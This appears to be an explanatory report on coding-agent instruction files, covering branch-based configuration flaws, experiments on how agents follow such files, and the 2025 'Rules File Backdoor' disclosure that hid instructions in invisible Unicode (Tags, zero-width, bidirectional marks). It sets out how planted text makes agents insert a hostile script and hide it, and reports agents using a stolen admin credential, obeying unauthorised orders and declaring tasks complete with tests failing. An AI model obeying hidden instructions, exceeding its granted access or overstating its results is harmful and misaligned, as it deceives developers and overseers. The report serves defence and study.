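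The outsider's gains are limited. GitHub warns that Copilot may not follow every instruction, and instructions to change its core function, such as telling it to block a merge, do not work. If the branch requires approving reviews, the outsider still needs one from a person with write permission. Copilot's reviews also run behind a firewall by default, except on an organisation's own machines. The most likely harm is a review with too few warnings, which matters most when a busy maintainer relies on Copilot to find problems.

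GitHub made the opposite choice for CODEOWNERS and uses the version on the base branch, so an outsider cannot avoid the leads' approval by deleting their line in the same pull request. The outsider can still change the instructions that the AI reviewer receives for that pull request.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code on GitHub pull requests and issues, now takes some configuration from the base branch after a serious flaw. *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, reports that versions before 1.0.74 checked out the head branch and started the tool servers listed in that branch's `.mcp.json` file. If an automatic trigger or a privileged user started Claude on a stranger's pull request, the stranger could run code on the machine and steal the secrets available to it. The corrected version restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder from the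 base branch before Claude Code starts.

That entry does not mention CLAUDE.md. In an April GitHub comment, a user named mahangu (2026) credited a maintainer with an earlier change that restored the root CLAUDE.md from the base branch, and asked for a review of a proposal to do the same for nested CLAUDE.md files. If this account is right, the action protected the root file but left the nested ones exposed, as the shop's code-owner pattern did.

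On a developer's own computer, an agent loads the version of AGENTS.md in the branch that is checked out. If a maintainer checks out an outsider's branch to try it and starts an agent there, the agent loads the outsider's AGENTS.md before anyone has approved it.

It is less clear which branch the hosted review services for Codex, Cursor and Gemini read the instruction file from. A team can test its own service by opening a pull request that adds a harmless naming rule to the file, along with code that breaks the rule. If the review flags the name, the service read the file from the head branch.

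### How often the files change

Several surveys of public repositories have examined what people do with these files once they exist. *Agent READMEs* began with projects where coding agents had already contributed, kept the 8,370 with at least five stars, and searched their root folders for instruction files. Dos Santos and colleagues picked the most-starred applications that had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in January 2026. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) started from a dataset of 36,710 real software projects and kept instruction files of at least 20 lines that named at least one folder or file.

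| Survey | Files | Repositories | Files with no edits after the first commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent READMEs* | 2,303 | 1,925 | 33% (Claude Code), 40% (Copilot), 41% (Codex) |
| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 24% |
| Ghimire and Damian | 3,602 | 3,346 | 38% |

Most files change after they are written, and those in the most popular projects seem to change more. Zarzycki's census fits this pattern, with later edits in four out of five sets of instructions, according to Ghimire and Damian's summary. The shares are only roughly comparable because some files had little time to change. Ghimire and Damian could follow the median file for only 67 days.

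The changes are mostly small additions. In *Agent READMEs*, the median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. Commits to the same file were typically about a day apart for Claude Code and Codex, and three days apart for Copilot. Two people also classified 100 later commits by hand, and 92 of these added, changed or removed actual instructions. (The pair disagreed on 34 commits, which a third person settled.)

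A reviewer therefore sees a steady run of short additions to a file that keeps growing. In the sample of 100 popular projects, dos Santos and colleagues found 42 files longer than 200 lines, the longest with 1,477. They also confirmed contradictory instructions in 16 files. One file told the agent to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, in `packages/components`. A reviewer who saw only the second instruction in a diff would have had no reason to object.

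### Who or what writes them

About a quarter of the files in Ghimire and Damian's sample had a visible trace of a coding agent in their first commit, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. This is only a rough estimate of how many files agents helped write, because an agent may have prepared the commit without writing the instructions, and many agents leave no trace. Robbes and colleagues caution that the visible record of agent activity is partial, and that some tools let users control how an agent's role appears in a commit. The true share could well be higher than 25%.

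dos Santos and colleagues were interested in files that `/init` generates and nobody revisits, a problem they call "init fossilization". They counted the 24 files with a single commit as cases of it. The projects themselves were still active, and two had more than 1,500 commits after the file appeared. But a single commit does not show that an agent wrote the file. A developer may have written a good one by hand and seen no need to touch it.

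### What the files leave out

Instruction files rarely cover security. *Agent READMEs* labelled 332 of its files by topic and found testing in 75.9% and security in 14.8%. The two labellers agreed on about 80% of their labels and a third person resolved the rest, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to come from labelling disagreements.

Most of these files contain no security rule that would conflict with a planted instruction to fetch a script or skip a check. A team that leaves out a security section isn't necessarily careless, since it may enforce its rules in the harness's settings or in automated checks.

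### How they go out of date

Ghimire and Damian compared the files' statements with the code. They first checked 41,090 mentions of folders and files. Their program could not find about 5% of the paths, but a manual check of a sample of these showed that many were examples or placeholders. They estimate that 2.2% of the mentions were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. Slightly more than half of the wrong mentions were already wrong when they were written.

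Of 44,732 mentions in instruction files that were correct at first, 2.6% became wrong over a median of 1.7 months. People or agents corrected 61% of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The uncorrected ones had been out of date for a median of 59 days. Copilot's files had the lowest correction rate, at 43%, compared with 73% for AGENTS.md files.

Rules about the code were less accurate than the paths. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules on which parts of a program may import which others, and converted each into an automated check. A language model drafted the checks and a person reviewed them all. At least 33 rules (18%) were false when they were added to the file, and in most of these cases the code already broke the rule. One project's file banned the library `encoding/json` from its business code, which imported it in 107 places.

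Some of these rules describe the code a team wants to have, and a few files include a note that a migration is under way. A colleague could ask which code to imitate, but an agent has the rule in its instructions and 107 examples that contradict it. A false rule also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it, because a reviewer may have approved it as a goal.

### Whether anyone reviews the changes

None of these surveys measured how often a second person reviews changes to instruction files, or how many projects give the files a code owner. The nearest figure comes from dos Santos and colleagues, who traced all 760 commits to their 100 files back to 383 pull requests. They discarded pull requests that had no discussion, those where only bots or people answering bots commented, and those where nobody discussed the instruction file. Of the 17 that remained, only two discussed a problem with the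 file's configuration.

The 4% figure suggests that people seldom discuss the wording of agent instructions in public, even in very popular projects. It isn't a review rate, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and approve it without a comment. It also doesn't show how many changes skipped review altogether, since one pull request can contain several commits.

Researchers could answer part of the question by surveying public repositories and checking whether any pattern in the CODEOWNERS file covers each instruction file. This would reveal gaps like the one in the shop's payments folder. It would be harder to find out whether the owners' approval is mandatory, because that setting is not in the repository's files. GitHub notes that rulesets, its newer alternative to branch protection, are easier to inspect without administrator access, so researchers could start with the projects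 that use them.

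## Experiments on how closely agents follow legitimate files

A line in AGENTS.md has authority only to the extent that agents act on it. In 2026 several researchers tested this with ordinary project rules and no attacker. Their results seem to conflict unless one distinguishes compliance, where the agent follows the file's instructions, from benefit, where the task turns out better than it would have without the file. If the shop's AGENTS.md has a rule to run the full test suite after every edit, an agent that does so ten times has complied ten times, but it may be no closer to fixing the refund bug, and the user has paid for the extra work.

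### When the file contradicts the code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured compliance most directly. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention but the existing code consistently used another. In one project, the file had an instruction to report status messages with `print`, but the existing modules all used Python's `logging` library. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each project, describing only the feature in the request, and used a script to check which convention the new code followed. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice and tested each in both directions, swapping which convention was in the file and which was in the code, so that a model's general tendency to use `logging`, for example, would not skew the total.

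The new code matched the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. Codex followed the file in 93.9% of choices and Claude Code in 86.4%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, and in one reply it described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

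On two of the 16 kinds of choice, the handling of money and of configuration, Claude Code went along with the file less than half the time. A strong default in the model could explain this, because the file would match that default in only about half of the projects.

Xu and Wu attribute the general result to how the file and the code reach the model. The harness delivers the file in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank below user messages. Claude Code also introduces CLAUDE.md with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written," although Anthropic's manual describes the file in much weaker terms. But this introduction can't be the main cause, because Codex adds no such sentence and complied more often.

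They then repeated the runs with one more sentence in the user's global instruction file. The added sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs, compared with 89.4% of runs before.

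This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they never tested the stale line itself as tool output. A simpler possible explanation is that the line about `print` is an instruction, while the old modules are only examples of what other people wrote. A new employee might well follow the written rule too. Either way, the result fits poorly with OpenAI's ranking of the files. One sentence in the global file, which ranks lowest, reversed almost every outcome. It could do so because it contradicted no particular project rule and settled a question that the project's file had left open.

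### Following a file without benefiting from it

*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether instruction files help agents complete real programming tasks. The popular repositories in the usual benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, had no instruction files written by their developers, so the researchers built a second set of 138 tasks from pull requests in 12 lesser-known Python repositories that had them. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model.

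Each agent attempted the tasks both without an instruction file and with one that a model had generated using the agent's recommended set-up command. On the 138 new tasks, each agent also worked with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed the task's tests.

The February 2026 version of the paper reports that developer-written files raised success by 4% on average, with gains for every agent except Claude Code. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition. A later version describes the gain as marginal and not statistically significant. Generated files lowered success by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and by 2% on the new tasks, but neither loss was statistically significant.

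The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files made runs 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks. For developer-written files, the paper reports a maximum increase of 19%, but its cost table shows a 42% increase for Codex with GPT-5.2, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. The average increase across the four agents works out to about 19%, so the reported figure is probably the average.

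Agents used tools far more often when the instruction file mentioned them, so disobedience doesn't explain why the files failed to help. Agents used uv, a package manager for Python, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of this gap comes from the projects themselves, since a team that mentions uv in its file probably uses uv. But on the same tasks, agents given an instruction file also ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools than agents without one.

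Much of this extra activity did not help the agents solve their tasks. Eight of the 12 developer-written files included an overview of the codebase, but agents with a file took about as many steps as agents without one to reach the code they needed to change. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps, partly because it kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although the harness had already put the text in its prompt. With developer-written files, GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out what to do. The team concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that developers should keep their files minimal.

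The tests in this experiment checked only whether the code behaved as the task described. Suppose the shop's file requires every change to include a line in the changelog. An agent that obeys takes an extra step that doesn't raise its score, even though the maintainers want the changelog kept. The experiment is good evidence on whether the files help agents resolve issues, but it has little bearing on whether they make the result easier for a maintainer to accept.

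Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment in July with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. It used 17 tasks from three Python repositories, and both agents attempted 15 of the tasks. There were three conditions: no repository guidance, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages the agent could look things up in. For two of the repositories, the wiki pages held far more text than the AGENTS.md. Agents attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

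| Guidance | Claude Code, runs that passed | Codex, runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, so it is only weak evidence that the files make no difference. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

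Khatri's findings on the attempts that narrowly failed are more informative. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure instead. In another, the agent built a whole optimisation step, but it contained a bug. The agents had the project facts they needed but made engineering mistakes, which a general guide to the repository is unlikely to prevent.

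One file, the AGENTS.md of the opshin compiler, did change how Claude Code worked. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and the average attempt time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Success rates did not change. The effect needs further testing, because Khatri noticed it after the fact in only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file.

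Khatri also deleted AGENTS.md from the repository and inserted the text by hand, into the system prompt for Claude Code and at the start of the user's request for Codex. Claude Code normally puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, so in the system prompt the text had, if anything, more authority than usual.

An earlier experiment, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents with a file finished sooner and produced less text, which seems to contradict the ETH Zurich result on cost. Khatri suggests that the results differ because one team studied Codex and the other Claude, but that can't be the whole explanation, since *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also covered Codex with two models, as well as Qwen Code. The contents of the files may matter more. Following a warning about a slow test suite saves an agent time, while following an instruction to test more thoroughly makes it take longer.

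### One rule and two readings

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gives the clearest example of an agent that followed a file and did worse. Dhuri, an independent researcher, tested whether a rules file works as a control on a coding agent or only as advice. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the first run in October.

The experiment used 20 small web applications, each with three sequential tasks and hidden tests. Claude Code worked through all 20, while Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source harness, here with a DeepSeek model) worked through 12 each. Every agent ran separately with no file, with a 278-word file of security and quality rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length that had no checkable rules. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

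Two of the rules turned out to conflict. One required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The other required any handler that a caller might retry to check an idempotency key, and gave webhooks and payment calls as examples. The key lets the server recognise duplicate requests. If a customer's phone loses its connection and sends the same refund request twice, both copies have the same key, so the server pays only once.

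Codex applied the second rule broadly and required a key on routes whose tasks had not mentioned one. Dhuri's hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. The other three agents followed the task as written.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

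The percentages are average shares of hidden tests passed after the third task. Codex scored 100% with the neutral file, which indicates that the rules, rather than the extra text alone, caused its drop. In matched comparisons, the drop was 7.7 points across all four agents and 1.3 points with Codex excluded.

Whether Codex obeyed the file is partly a matter of interpretation. It followed the line about keys, and another line told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement but also warned them against inventing scope. Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tests, did not plan the conflict. He scored it on the view that the task takes priority, but accepts that the file's text supports Codex's reading. Another author could have written tests that sent a key and checked for duplicates, and the other three agents might then have lost points. The fall from 99.0% to 67.7%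 therefore measures how far Codex's interpretation was from Dhuri's.

It is still strong evidence that coding agents give repository files authority. One line in the file changed what Codex built in six of its 12 projects, although no task had asked for the feature. The user's request takes priority over the file, but that gave no protection because the tasks didn't mention keys.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex also reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed, so what it said about them was true. In each project where this happened, Codex wrote in its first message that the new route required a key, so a careful reader could have stopped the mistake at that point.

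All 11 steps come from four projects, because the second and third tasks built on the code from the first. Dhuri ran each combination of agent, project and condition only once, so nobody knows how often Codex would read the rule this way again. The published plan specified GPT-5.6 Sol, but Dhuri left the model setting out of the command, so the result comes from Codex's default model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

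The experiment could not have shown a benefit from the file, because even without it the agents wrote none of the kinds of bug that its rules were meant to prevent. Dhuri's automated checks for those bugs raised 31 alarms, all of them false.

### Rules that forbid something

Dhuri also put three of the agents in situations where finishing the job, or following something they read, could lead them to do something forbidden. (The money for Gemini CLI had run out.) There were four kinds:

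- The approved service refuses a request, and the documentation describes an old route marked "do not use" that would work.
- The agent's credential has expired, and a more powerful one is lying in the repository next to a destructive administrator command.
- A document, a comment or some data contains an instruction to send the agent's access token to another address.
- A file in the repository recommends an invented package for a job that Python's standard library can do.

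Each kind had five projects, giving 15 runs per condition, and the rules file for each had one extra rule against the forbidden action. In the first three kinds, Dhuri could also place a gate, a simple program that blocked and logged forbidden requests, in front of the service.

The agents were supposed to run both with and without the gate, but an error in Dhuri's script left the gate on for every run with no file or with the rules file. Only the neutral-file runs had no gate. The experiment was meant to compare how often agents succeeded in breaking a rule with and without the rules file, but the data show only how often they tried and were blocked.

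Agents tried in 5 of 90 runs, 3 of the 45 without a file and 2 of the 45 with the rules file. OpenCode made all five attempts. A difference of one run is too small to compare the two conditions, and Dhuri had in any case required at least 20 runs per condition before drawing a conclusion.

Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 ungated runs with the neutral file, and the service refused them in three of those runs. The ungated runs aren't a fair comparison for the gated ones, because an agent that meets the gate gets a message that a gate has blocked it, and may then give up or try something else. The invented package had no gate in any condition. In one of 45 runs, with the neutral file, Codex added the package to the project's list of required packages and stopped only when the installation failed.

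The only sign that a rule changed behaviour was in how often OpenCode used the powerful credential. It did so in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not been given for the task, and in the five runs with that file, no such credential reached the service. In one of those runs, OpenCode took an administrator's credential from a backup file and sent it with a destructive command, but the gate blocked the request. The rule may have had a large effect, but five runs are very few and this was one of many secondary measures, so the difference could be due to chance.

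### How rules fare in longer work

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI tested agents on rulebooks far longer than any normal instruction file. They wrote 65 office tasks set in invented companies, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages to follow. A typical task was to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. A program checked about 13 criteria per task on average. Most criteria required an action specified in the handbook, and 28% required the agent to avoid something it prohibits.

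Under strict grading, an agent passes a trial only if it meets every criterion. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of 30 model configurations, passing 36.2% of trials. Most of the other leading configurations passed fewer than 25%.

Agents follow individual rules more often than these scores suggest. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 92.5% of the time would meet all 13 in about 36% of trials (0.925^13 ≈ 0.36). Real failures tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration, but the results with looser grading are consistent with it. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed criterion per trial, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. They add that the missed criterion is often the important one, such as an approval or an order to stop.

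Their examples show how an agent can recognise a rule and still break it. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone that day, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial it searched for written authorisation from the two people, found none and went ahead. In a finance task, Opus 4.8 checked who had approved a $7,500 item and found that it was the junior analyst who had spent the money, but then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the analyst was the company's controller. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that was one day too old, without opening the file, and reported that it had acted "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure."

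Panavas and colleagues believe that a handbook's influence on the model fades as the work goes on and other messages compete with it. They base this on reading failed trials and did not test it by varying the length of the work. The evidence from coding agents is also tentative. Dhuri looked for fading over the three tasks in each project and could not confirm it. Dhuri also reports that Damon McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found, in an exploratory analysis, that the agent became less likely to comply as it wrote more functions.

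The 36.2% figure is not an estimate of how often agents obey AGENTS.md. A harness puts an instruction file straight into the prompt, but in the handbook tasks the agent had to open a PDF, Word or HTML file with its tools. The rules therefore arrived as tool output, although the request or system prompt usually pointed to them. The figure also includes ordinary mistakes in office work. The type of failure does carry over to coding, where an agent can also find a rule, cite it and act against it.

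### Why a file can steer an agent and still fail as a safeguard

An instruction that agents usually follow can be good enough for steering, but a safeguard also has to hold in exceptional cases. Suppose the shop's agents follow any given line 90% of the time, close to the rate that Xu and Wu measured. If the line tells them to use `print`, nine-tenths of the new code will do so and a reviewer can correct the rest. If the line forbids changing the live refunds table, and 20 sessions a day give an agent some reason to change it, the shop should expect two violations a day. Even at 99% compliance, the chance of at least one violation in 200 such sessions would be 87%, assuming the sessions are independent (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87).

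The compliance rates for conventions may not carry over to prohibitions. In Xu and Wu's projects, the file competed only with old code, and nobody asked the agent to do the opposite. In the case of the vice-president's email, a rule conflicted with a direct order, and in the case of the spare credential, a rule conflicted with finishing the job. A prohibition matters only when the agent has some reason to do the forbidden act, so 90% compliance on conventions is no reason to expect 90% on prohibitions.

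A team also can't be sure in advance how an agent will interpret a rule. Three agents followed Dhuri's line about idempotency keys in one way and Codex followed it in another, and a team switching from Claude Code to Codex could not have predicted the difference from the file. Making the line stricter would not clearly help, since Codex lost its points by interpreting it strictly. Rules that the harness or another program enforces don't depend on the model's interpretation.

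Partial compliance is a bigger problem for a team that needs a prohibition to hold in every session than for an attacker, who needs a planted instruction to copy out a password to work only once.

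## The 2025 disclosure of rules files with hidden Unicode text

Before an agent can follow a planted instruction, the instruction has to get past the file's reviewers. If an outsider's pull request adds a line to the shop's AGENTS.md about copying out a password, even a hurried maintainer will probably reject it. On 18 March 2025, the security company Pillar Security published a way to add such a line without the maintainer seeing it. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) named the attack the "Rules File Backdoor", after the older term for instruction files.

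### The demonstration

Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice on writing HTML but also contained instructions in characters that the editor did not display. With this file in the project, they asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The page it produced had an extra tag that makes a visitor's browser run a script from a site the attacker controls. The agent's reply to the developer did not mention the script. A second video shows the same sequence in GitHub Copilot.

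Besides the instruction to add the script, the hidden text described the script as a security requirement and, SC Media reports, appealed to company policy. Another instruction was not to mention the script, and the agent left it out of its chat replies.

The hidden characters concealed the instruction, but the script tag it produced appeared in the new page in ordinary letters, where anyone who read the code could find it. Karliner advises developers to look for unexpected links to outside resources like this one. Explaining the tag would be harder, because no visible rule mentions a script. A developer might assume the tag was a quirk of the model, delete it, and get another one in the next page.

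Pillar also found that the hidden text was invisible to people reviewing pull requests on GitHub, including pull requests to public collections of rules files, from which developers copy rules into their own projects. Karliner writes that a poisoned file can also spread through project templates and developer forums, and that it often survives when someone forks the repository.

The demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible in two leading products in early 2025. Karliner doesn't report which model each editor was running or how many attempts the demonstration took, so the attack in the video might work every time or only once in fifty attempts. Pillar sells protection for AI systems and offers a free scanner for rules files, so it had a commercial reason to show the attack at its most striking.

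The demonstration also does not show that anyone had used the method against a real project. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database of AI attacks, classifies the demonstration as an exercise in its entry *Rules File Backdoor*.

Pillar did not compare the hidden rule with the same rule in plain text. Agents followed about 90% of the ordinary, visible conventions in Xu and Wu's projects, so they may well have followed a visible rule about the script too. The invisible characters probably hid the rule from people without making agents more likely to follow it.

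### How text can be present but invisible

A computer stores text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns a number, called a code point, to every character. Capital H, for example, is U+0048. To display a file, an editor looks up each number and draws the matching shape. Some characters have no shape because their purpose is to affect the characters around them. A language model receives the numbers, regrouped into the units it was trained on, instead of the shapes, so its input includes the characters that the editor left blank.

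Karliner attributes the concealment to "zero-width joiners, bidirectional text markers, and other invisible characters". The article's references also point to another set, the Tags block. These characters do different things, and reviewers need to look for them in different ways.

**Bidirectional marks** control the direction of text. A sentence that mixes English with Hebrew or Arabic may need them, because English runs left to right and the other two run right to left. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson give a minimal example in which the letters a, b, c between two such marks appear on screen as c, b, a. Software that reads the file still receives a, b, c. An attacker can use the marks to make a person and a model read the same sentence differently, but every letter still appears on the screen.

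**Zero-width characters** take up no space. Some Indian scripts use them to control how letters join, and many emoji combine several symbols with one. Two different zero-width characters can also serve as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, with eight for each letter or space. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used this code to hide the harmless test instruction "Reply VIOLET", turning its 12 characters into 96 invisible ones.

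**The Tags block** can hide text without binary code. It runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F, and according to AWS, its characters were originally invisible labels for the language of a text. The block mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, with each character moved up by E0000 in hexadecimal. The Tags counterpart of H (U+0048) is U+E0048. Most programs don't display these characters, so an attacker can use them to hide a whole sentence. In the reference list of Pillar's own article, the title of one link includes a joking request, written in Tags characters, to any AI model that reads the page.

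**Variation selectors**, which specify the form of the preceding character, can also hide a message. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) counts 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte.

| Characters | Ordinary use | What an attacker can do with them | Bytes needed to hide 200 English letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional marks | Mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English | Change the order in which visible text appears | They hide no letters |
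| Zero-width characters | Joining letters and emoji | Spell a message in binary | 4,800 |
| Tags | A few flag emoji | Spell a message letter by letter | 800 |
| Variation selectors | Choosing the form of an emoji or letter | Spell a message byte by byte | 800 |

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. In all three, 130 of the characters had no visible effect, but some of those could still appear in other editors or browsers. A file that looks normal to a maintainer in one program may therefore look different in a colleague's editor.

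### How to find hidden text

The hidden text is easy to find without relying on the display, because it adds to the file's size. In UTF-8, the usual format for storing Unicode text, a plain English letter takes one byte and a Tags character takes four, so an instruction of 200 hidden characters adds 800 bytes. If the shop's AGENTS.md displays 5,000 plain characters but takes up 5,800 bytes on disk, someone should investigate the difference. The command `wc -c AGENTS.md` gives the size in bytes. The difference alone doesn't prove that the file contains hidden text, because curly quotation marks, accented letters and emoji also take more than one byte each.

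If someone adds hidden text to an existing line, Git marks the line as changed even though the old and new versions look identical, which can give a reviewer another clue. The reviewer doesn't get this clue when the whole file is new.

A program that lists every unusual character is more reliable than either method. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, built one that raises a high alert for more than ten Tags characters in a row. This threshold allows legitimate emoji such as the Scottish flag, which contains six. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned copy, raising an alarm if control or format characters are missing from the copy, and displaying invisible characters in anything that resembles code.

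Scanners for the more common hidden characters produce many false alarms. For Boucher and Anderson's research, GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for suspicious bidirectional marks. It found 7,444 commits, and 98.8% of the results were false positives, such as badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. Rehberger warns in *Sneaky Bits* that ordinary text often contains a few hidden characters, and that his own tool probably doesn't cover every such character.

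Checking text against a list of permitted characters avoids the need to know every bad one. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, adopted this approach in May 2025. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) that an automated job checks the whole repository and fails if it finds any character outside ASCII, apart from a short list of exceptions. A team could apply the same rule to an AGENTS.md written in English with little effort, but would need a more selective check for one written in Hindi or Arabic.

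### From compilers to language models

In 2021, Boucher and Anderson, both then at Cambridge, popularized the idea of hiding an attack in the way text is displayed. They targeted compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. Compilers usually read characters in their stored order and ignore the marks that change how an editor displays them. In one Python example, the word `return` appears on screen as part of a comment, which the computer should skip. In the stored order, it is a real command that ends the function early, so the program never deducts money from a customer's account. The method worked in all twelve programming languages they tried.

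The researchers gave software suppliers 99 days to prepare before publishing. Of the nineteen they contacted, nine committed to a patch. The Rust project made its compiler reject bidirectional marks, while the Java team replied that code editors should deal with the problem, not the language. GitHub added a warning banner, but only to files containing bidirectional marks, according to its *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021).

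An attacker using this method had to arrange the visible characters so that they made valid code in one order and innocent-looking code in another. This isn't necessary with language models, because they can act on text that is entirely invisible. In January 2024 Riley Goodside showed that invisible text pasted into ChatGPT could make it create an image. Rehberger followed within days with *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Embrace The Red that released a tool to encode and decode Tags text. He suggested that models could read the characters because their training data had contained some.

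Rehberger also pointed out that the method weakens human approval as a safeguard, since people may forward, copy or approve text without knowing what is in it. A year later, Pillar put the hidden text in a file that the harness loads as guidance in every session, so the attacker no longer had to persuade someone to paste the text into a chat.

### How Cursor and GitHub replied

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor said the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it concluded that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more detail and another demonstration, but on 8 March Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side. Pillar reported the problem to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. This account of the replies comes from Pillar's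 summary, which may leave out some of the companies' reasoning.

This position is defensible because an attacker who can get a file into a repository can also get malicious code into it, and nobody expects an editor's maker to vouch for every project its customers open. Pillar's attack also requires someone to accept the poisoned file.

But the argument holds only if users can see what they are accepting. A maintainer at the shop could review a rules file properly, reading every line and finding only advice on HTML, and still miss the attack. The maintainer could run a scanner, but would first need to know that hidden text exists. When GitHub added its banner for bidirectional marks in 2021, it had already accepted that people can't review characters they don't see.

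GitHub's reply was instead about reviewing the code Copilot writes, and it is stronger there because the script tag was visible. But Karliner warns that a hidden rule could make an agent choose a weak encryption method or leave out a check on user input, and a reviewer may miss either even after reading all the code. The reply also suits a tool that suggests code better than an agent that runs commands, since a command may do damage before anyone reads the code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that even when an agent asks for approval, bidirectional marks in a command may lead the user to approve something other than what the screen shows.

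The makers of the harness can fix this much more easily than its users. They can remove Tags characters once, in the code that loads the file, instead of relying on thousands of teams to find them. This would do little harm, because almost nobody needs Tags characters in an instruction file except for a few flag emoji. Zero-width characters are harder to handle. Graves cautions that removing all of them would damage text in some Indian scripts and many emoji, and recommends filtering the patterns that hidden messages use.

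### What GitHub's warning covers

On 1 May 2025, seven weeks after placing the responsibility on users, GitHub announced a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub cited Pillar's disclosure and Rehberger's work on Tags, and explained that hidden characters can cause code to be interpreted differently from how it looks, "especially by AI". It advises people who see the warning to open the file in an editor that shows hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that the characters are necessary.

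The warning doesn't help a developer who downloads the repository without viewing the file on github.com and opens AGENTS.md in an editor that leaves the characters blank. The hidden text reaches the model whether or not the website showed a warning. Files that arrive in an installed package or a project template may never appear on github.com.

GitHub's notice describes a warning on a file's contents. It doesn't mention the pull request's diff view, where Pillar had found the characters invisible and where a maintainer decides whether to merge. It also doesn't suggest that the warning blocks a merge. A team can check what reviewers see by opening a test pull request with one Tags character in a rules file.

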